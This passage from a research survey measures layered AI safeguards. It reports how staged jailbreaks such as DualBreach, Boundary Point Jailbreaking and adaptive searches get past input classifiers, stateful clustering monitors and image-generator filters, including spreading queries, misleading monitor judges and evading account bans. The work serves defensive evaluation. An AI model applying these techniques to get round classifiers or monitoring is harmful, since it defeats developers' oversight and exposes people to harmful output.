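A layer at another stage can still stop an attack whose developers did not plan for it. PRP, for example, had no request filter to get past. When *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) tested it against four target models with Llama Guard 3 checking the requests, it failed every time on two sets of harmful requests. It succeeded on 36% to 50% of a third set, but Llama Guard 3 let through 57% of that set even without an attack.

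DualBreach, Huang and colleagues' own attack, is designed to defeat both the guard and the language model. It first rewrites the request to look benign, then adjusts the prompt against a guard and a language model at the same time, using copies on the attacker's own computers. Against GPT-4 with Llama Guard 3, it succeeded on an average of 93.67% of requests and needed 1.77 queries per success. On AdvBench, one of the three sets of requests, it succeeded 90% of the time when the guard also checked the answers, compared with 91% when it didn't.

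The joint adjustment accounts for only part of these success rates. PAP, which takes no account of the guard, averaged 88.33% in the same test, though it needed about twice as many queries. When each attack had only one try, DualBreach averaged 61% against GPT-4, but its initial rewriting step alone reached 56%. Most of the success therefore came from making the request look benign, which helps against both the guard and the model.

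### Twelve defenses, each on its own

The difficulty of a staged attack depends on the difficulty of its stages, and a determined attacker can often beat a single layer. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted each attack to its defense and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

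Fixed attacks on Spotlighting had succeeded a few percent of the time or less, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit breaking failed on every harmful request tested. Among the filters, PIGuard did best, letting through 71% of attacks, while Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90%.

The search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which commercial services rarely show. Ma and colleagues' attacker, which didn't have these scores, got past PIGuard only 28% of the time. The gap suggests that detailed feedback and a large budget help an attacker, although the tests also used different models and tasks.

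More than 500 competition participants collectively beat every defense in a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

Nasr and colleagues add that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem and that their attacks work even against combined filters. But they tested each defense in isolation, so their percentages indicate how hard one stage is to defeat and can't show how well a stack would have performed.

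### An attack that needs one bit per query

STACK's stronger version needed to know which layer had blocked a request. AISI later built an attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), that needs to know only whether the system blocked it. The lack of a starting signal had limited the search on Claude Opus 4. The new attack gets around this by beginning with easier versions of the harmful request, on which small improvements are visible, and working up to the real one.

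The attack was tested in November 2025 on the classifiers that screened for biological misuse of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Human red-teamers had earlier spent about 3,700 hours trying to break Anthropic's classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak.

| | Anthropic's classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
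| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained, so they aren't attack success rates. The averages leave out attempts that got no answer. With some further prompting, the average against Anthropic's classifiers rose to 68%. The attacks also worked on questions not used in the search. Anthropic confirmed that the result against its classifiers would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty program.

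This attack was also staged. A person had already found a simple jailbreak that got past the target model's refusals, so the automated search had to beat only the classifiers. The results therefore don't show how well the search would do if it also had to get past the refusals.

At these prices, a million queries would cost roughly $260 to $500, so the million tries that two independent layers seem to require would not deter an attacker who could send them unnoticed. Avoiding notice would be difficult, because the search triggers a very large number of flags. AISI used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and Davies and colleagues expect that ordinary accounts would have been banned.

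The method also takes skill. According to UK AISI's summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with AISI's help. AISI withheld some details, and both companies have since developed countermeasures.

Some safeguards have become much slower to break. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December talk (Davies, 2025), compared two models released six months apart. AISI's team broke the first in about 10 minutes using an already public attack, but needed more than seven hours for the second. Attacks took longer where companies had invested in safeguards. On a single model, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Davies calls time a rough measure, and the team had still broken every model it tested.

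### Hiding which layer blocked a request

If staged attacks depend on knowing which layer acted, an obvious defense is to hide that information. McKenzie and colleagues recommend giving every refusal the same form and response time. One way to do this is to run each request through all the stages, even after an early one has flagged it.

The researchers did not directly test the effect of hiding individual filters' results. The fall from 71% to 33% between their two attacks does not isolate that effect, because the second attack used about a thirtieth of the computing and a different kind of search. It also had some of the information that hiding would remove, since the researchers had checked its text against individual filters.

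Bayoumi and colleagues found that their attacker did nearly as well when it learned only that each try had failed as when it could read the replies. This shows that hiding replies does little to stop someone who simply keeps trying. It leaves open how much it would hinder a staged search if the attacker could not tell the layers apart. Their defense already replaced every answer that its output check blocked with a refusal, so even the attacker who read the replies never learned directly which layer had acted. That attacker also had just ten tries and always wrote whole prompts.

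Boundary Point Jailbreaking gives a better reason to doubt the value of uniform refusals. Once an attacker has a reliable jailbreak for the target model, any refusal most likely comes from a classifier, however it is worded. Uniform refusals should therefore help most before the attacker has beaten any layer, and less after each success.

Anthropic's final classifier system uses little compute because few requests reach its second stage. Running every stage on every request would disguise the timing but give up most of that saving. Replacing a refusal with another model's answer can still reveal the classifier's decision. An older model answers flagged requests, so a user who can tell it from Claude Fable 5.1 knows when the classifier has flagged a request.

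### Keeping the classifiers private

An attacker with a copy of a filter can test attacks on it without sending the developer any queries. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies not to release their production filters or close variants of them, and not to offer them as separate moderation services. They also suggest training the filters on private data to make them less similar to anything an attacker can download.

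The evidence that this helps is mixed. Text developed on a simple Qwen3 filter carried over well enough to a differently prompted Gemma 2 filter to give the 33%, so a stand-in from another company can be good enough. Huang and colleagues also adjusted prompts against Llama Guard 3 and then sent them to four other guards:

| Guard | Plain harmful requests that passed | DualBreach prompts that passed |
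|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NeMo | 20% to 66% | 97% to 100% |
| Guardrails AI | 2% to 54% | 85% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 86% to 99% | 100% |
| Google's moderation service | 30% to 47% | 41% to 45% |

The ranges cover three sets of requests. The attack carried over to NeMo and Guardrails AI. OpenAI's service let through nearly all requests, disguised or not, so its results can't show whether the attack transfers. On Google's service, disguised prompts got through more often than plain requests on one set and slightly less often on the other two. How far an attack carries over seems to depend on the pair of filters, and a developer can't assume that a private filter is different enough to block it.

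AISI's attack beat two private systems without using a stand-in for their classifiers. But because the systems were private, the attack required hundreds of thousands of queries to the live services, where the companies could notice them. This chance to detect an attack may be the main benefit of keeping a classifier private.

After reproducing the attack, Anthropic shared some preliminary findings with Davies and colleagues. Classifiers based on activation probes may resist it better than those that read text. Training classifiers on successful attack strings may help them detect new ones. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request may also help, even if each is vulnerable alone.

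### Watching many requests together

A classifier that evaluates each request separately cannot detect when someone sends thousands of slight variations on one request. AISI and Davies et al. both conclude that developers also need to look for patterns across traffic.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of a system that judges each request with a language model and also groups requests from all users by similarity of meaning. When a group reaches five requests, a stronger model reads a sample and decides whether together they look like an attack. If so, the system blocks all later requests that fall into that group.

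Researchers ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the older PAIR attack on 35 harmful behaviors. They then adapted both attacks in two ways, one that kept similar requests out of the same group and one that misled the model judging the groups.

| Setup | Boundary Point Jailbreaking | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Each request judged alone | 77% | 80% |
| Grouping added | 0% | 9% |
| Grouping, attacker spreads out requests | 97% | 100% |
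| Grouping, attacker misleads the group judge | 100% | 100% |

Grouping worked very well against attackers who did not expect it but failed against those who did. Attacks adapted to grouping worked better than ordinary attacks did without it. Sabolić and colleagues think this is because the text that defeated the grouping also made the first classifier less likely to flag an attack. If they are right, one piece of text weakened two layers, so the attacker needed less additional searching to get past the second.

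In a third attack, the attacker mixes harmful requests with harmless questions on a popular topic, which can get the system to block the whole topic for ordinary users too. This could cause so many false refusals that the developer has to switch the monitoring off, although the attack itself would not produce a harmful answer.

The classifiers were recent models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, but the researchers built the system themselves, so the results don't measure any company's deployed monitoring. An attack counted as successful if the system allowed the harmful request, even if no target model answered it. The attacker who spread out requests knew the defender's grouping settings, which was meant as a worst case.

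The defender saw only the text of the requests. A real provider also knows which account sent each request and can ban accounts that trigger many flags. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts, so the value of a ban depends partly on how hard it is to open a new account. In their work on GPT-5, McKenzie and colleagues exploited gaps in OpenAI's identity checks to start new conversations that OpenAI did not link to the flagged ones.

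## Do layered safeguards in image generators show the same pattern?

Two layers in an image generator can fail more independently than most of the text safeguards measured so far, but stacking them has much the same limits. In OpenAI's tests, the prompt check and the image check missed mostly different cases. But both checks did worse on the violations that a more cautious version of the model still produced, and adaptive attacks often get past stacked image filters.

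### Four stages of making a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by an encoded version of the prompt, until a picture remains. Safeguards can act at four points in this process.

A prompt filter, which may be a list of banned words, a text classifier or a language model, checks the request first. *Mind the Gap* (2026) says these filters remain common because they are convenient and take few resources. Concept removal changes the generator's weights to make it worse at drawing, for example, nudity. Guidance steers the picture as it forms, without changing the weights. *SafeGuider* (2025) gives the example of Safe Latent Diffusion, which adds a term to the generation process that pushes the picture away from unwanted concepts. Finally, a checker examines the finished picture and blocks it if it looks unsafe.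 In video systems, the checker typically examines a sample of frames and rejects the whole video if any of them looks harmful, according to *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026).

Anyone who downloads an open-weight generator can switch off three of these four layers. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) points out that the filters, guidance and checkers are part of the software around the model, so only changes to the weights stay in place.

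### CLIP on both sides of Stable Diffusion

Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator from 2022, did use CLIP both to encode the prompt and to check the picture. CLIP is a pair of OpenAI encoders, one for text and one for images, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The developers' model card on Hugging Face names a CLIP text encoder as the part that encodes the prompt. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the checker uses CLIP's image encoder. It blocks a picture if

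cos(e, cₖ) > τₖ for any k from 1 to 17

Here e is the picture's embedding, cₖ is the text embedding of the k-th banned concept, τₖ is that concept's threshold, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

In this design, a safeguard shares a component with the generator, not with another safeguard. If CLIP encodes a harmful word incorrectly, the generator may not draw the harmful thing, so the error does no damage. A joint failure becomes more plausible when a prompt filter also relies on CLIP, because it and the image check could then misclassify the same concept.

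The checker's best-known failures have simpler causes. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 banned concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the checker let violent images through. Adding unrelated details to a prompt also got images past the checker, because the embedding of a busy picture is further from any single concept. Some false alarms, however, came from CLIP's own associations. The checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's.

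*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tests different combinations of filters against its own attack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages. The results, shown below as attack success rates, are a rough test of whether two checks fail together when they share CLIP. Two of the image checks in the table, Q16 and Stable Diffusion's own checker, use CLIP embeddings.

| Picture check | No text filter | Keyword list | CLIP-based text filter |
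|---|---|---|---|
| None | not run | 48.7% | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuned image classifier | 36.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Q16 | 34.3% | 30.7% | 29.3% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 42.3% | 34.0% | 32.3% |

Adding the CLIP-based text filter lowered attack success by 5 and 10 points with the two picture checks that also use CLIP, while success rose by 8 points with the fine-tuned classifier. If sharing CLIP were a serious weakness, the filter should have added least to the two checks that share it. An added filter can only block more, so the 8-point rise must come from variation in the attack's search. The test used only 30 harmful prompts, too few to settle the question.

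In the same study, image checks generally did better than text filters. OpenAI's text moderator alone let through 47.3% of attacks, its image moderator 30.7%, and the two together 28.7%. The text moderator checked one harmless-looking message at a time, while the image combined the content of those messages. Adding a check on the accumulated conversation lowered attack success to 21.3%.

Video generators that accept a starting picture also need checks with enough context. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) describes a picture of hands beside a knife that could become a video of someone chopping vegetables or of self-harm, depending on the prompt. Checking only the picture doesn't reveal which video the user wants.

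### Attacks on one stage and on several

Researchers have found ways past each kind of layer. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), automated rewording raised the share of harmful prompts that got past the strongest of six text filters from 8.9% to 99.0%. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes prompts that get around concept removal, making altered models draw the content their developers had tried to remove.

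MMA-Diffusion, a 2024 attack, targeted the prompt filter and the picture checker together. One part found prompts that avoided banned words but kept an embedding similar to the original prompt's, and another steered the picture's embedding away from the checker's banned concepts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues note in *Mirage* (2026) that the attack needed the checker's internal scores and thresholds, which a commercial service would not reveal.

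Later attacks also worked on checkers they were not developed against. The attack in *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) was developed against Stable Diffusion's checker, but it succeeded 54% and 36% of the time against two others. The paper calls their architectures entirely dissimilar, but one is Q16, which uses CLIP, and the other also uses CLIP, as *DiffGuard* (2024) explains. This shared component may explain some of the transfer.

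Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that an attacker doesn't need the same component. They used public CLIP encoders to prepare altered input images that evaded checkers of different designs, including one that looks for particular body parts. They argue that well-trained models organize concepts in similar ways. But they also refined the images with a limited number of queries to the real system, so the attack didn't rely only on similarity between the models.

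A pipeline can also fail when its filter and generator share too little, because they may then represent the same prompt differently. In the *Dynamic Optimization* experiments, rewording prompts moved them from the unsafe to the safe region of the text filter's representation but hardly moved them in the generator's.

### Checks that read the generator's own representations

One way to close that gap is to have the filter use the same text encoding as the generator. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts three layers inside the generation process. A classifier uses the generator's encoding to judge the prompt, a second component edits the encoding of borderline prompts, and a detector checks the image about halfway through generation.

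The detector doesn't have to interpret a half-noisy picture. At each step, the generator predicts v, the direction from the noise to the finished picture, so the detector can estimate the result in advance:

estimated picture = xₜ + (1 − t)·v

Here xₜ is the current state, and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. Stopping a blocked request at this stage saves at least half of the generation steps.

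The researchers compared InGuard with a conventional stack on 10,000 prompts and five generators. The conventional stack used a separate text classifier and a check on the finished picture. Without safeguards, 44% to 57% of requests ended safely. The conventional stack raised this to 97.0% to 98.8%, and InGuard to 97.9% to 98.8%. InGuard also blocked or altered fewer harmless requests (2.6% to 4.5%, compared with 9.3% to 10.6%), although the researchers set InGuard's blocking thresholds for each generator and used one fixed setting for the conventional text classifier.

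Relying on the generator's own representations therefore did not measurably reduce protection on these prompts. Nobody adapted the prompts to the defense, so the test doesn't show what would happen under attack. It also didn't measure each layer's contribution within the complete system, so it can't show whether the layers miss the same cases.

### Blind tries and directed search

Stacking filters in an image generator works well against an attacker who rewords prompts at random. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, generated 10,000 random rewordings of harmful prompts and counted those that got past every filter while keeping their meaning. With a text filter alone, 12.3% succeeded. Adding an image filter lowered this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter that compares the text with the image lowered it to 0.4%. An attacker would need about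 8 random rewordings on average to get past the text filter alone and 250 to get past all three.

Wen and colleagues describe this decline as multiplicative. But they don't report how often the second and third filters let prompts through when used alone, so we can't tell from their figures whether the layers failed independently.

Their directed attack needed only six queries per prompt. It succeeded on 83% to 99% of a set of real users' prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in checker and one of five additional filters. The random test used different stacks, so the comparison is approximate. The attack succeeded on 44% of the same prompts against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, whose safeguards the researchers did not know.

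The attacker never learned which layer had blocked a prompt, but used a language model to predict what each kind of filter would block. Giving the same refusal from every layer would therefore not have stopped this attack. It is uncertain how much the predictions helped, because removing the language model lowered the success rate from 83% to 44% on one stack, but an even simpler version with no feedback reached 60%.

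Rewording a request to hide it from a text filter may also make the picture more explicit, and so easier for an image filter to catch. Wen and colleagues found that one rewording method succeeded 71% of the time against a keyword filter but only 56% against an image classifier. This is a reason to combine text and image checks, even if a persistent attacker can find prompts that get past both.

### OpenAI's results for each layer

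OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares filters on the prompt and image with a stack that also includes the chat model's refusals. The table shows its results converted into failure rates.

| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with refusals | False refusals, filters only | False refusals, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
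| From automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human red-teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals stopped about a third of the unsafe output that the filters missed, but more than doubled false refusals. On real-world scenarios, they had little effect on either. OpenAI did not report how the refusals performed without the filters, so their correlation with the filters is unknown.

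None of these studies reports a failure correlation (φ) between image-generation layers, but OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) contains the counts needed to calculate one. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then checked whether the prompt layer and the picture layer would each have caught the violations. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons before drawing and tries to turn harmful requests into safe ones. Because thinking mode produced few violations, OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more.

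| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations missed by the prompt layer | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Violations missed by the picture layer | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Violations missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Independence prediction | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| φ | 0.08 | 0.02 |

By the joint-miss formula, both correlations are far below their ceilings of 0.70 and 0.52. In instant mode, the correlation is barely distinguishable from zero, and the pair gives as much protection as about 1.8 independent layers. In thinking mode, the pair is equivalent to close to 2. Yang's pairs of language-model judges had a φ of at least 0.33, so a text check and an image check seem to complement each other much better than two judges reading the same text.

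This result covers fixed prompts and only the violations that OpenAI's automated grader recognized. If the grader misses the same kinds of violations as both layers, the test leaves out the pictures on which the layers fail together.

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many violations per picture as instant mode, but the share of pictures that were both unsafe and undetected hardly changed, at 0.84% compared with 0.87%. If the two filters had missed violations at the same rate as in instant mode, about 18 unsafe pictures would have got through in thinking mode, but 58 did.

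The simplest explanation is that thinking mode mostly avoided violations the filters would have caught anyway. Thinking mode and the filters would then stop many of the same violations, even though the two filters are nearly independent of each other. But thinking mode can also search the web and make several images from one prompt, which may make its violations harder to detect.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also found that the generator affected what a filter let through. With the same image filter applied, generators built on multimodal language models still released more unsafe images than diffusion models did.

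OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports results only for the whole system. The two new models showed users an unsafe picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, and neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI now also analyzes the prompt and any uploaded picture together, which addresses harm that depends on both. Without separate counts for each layer, outsiders can't tell how much that analysis adds or whether the layers still miss different cases.
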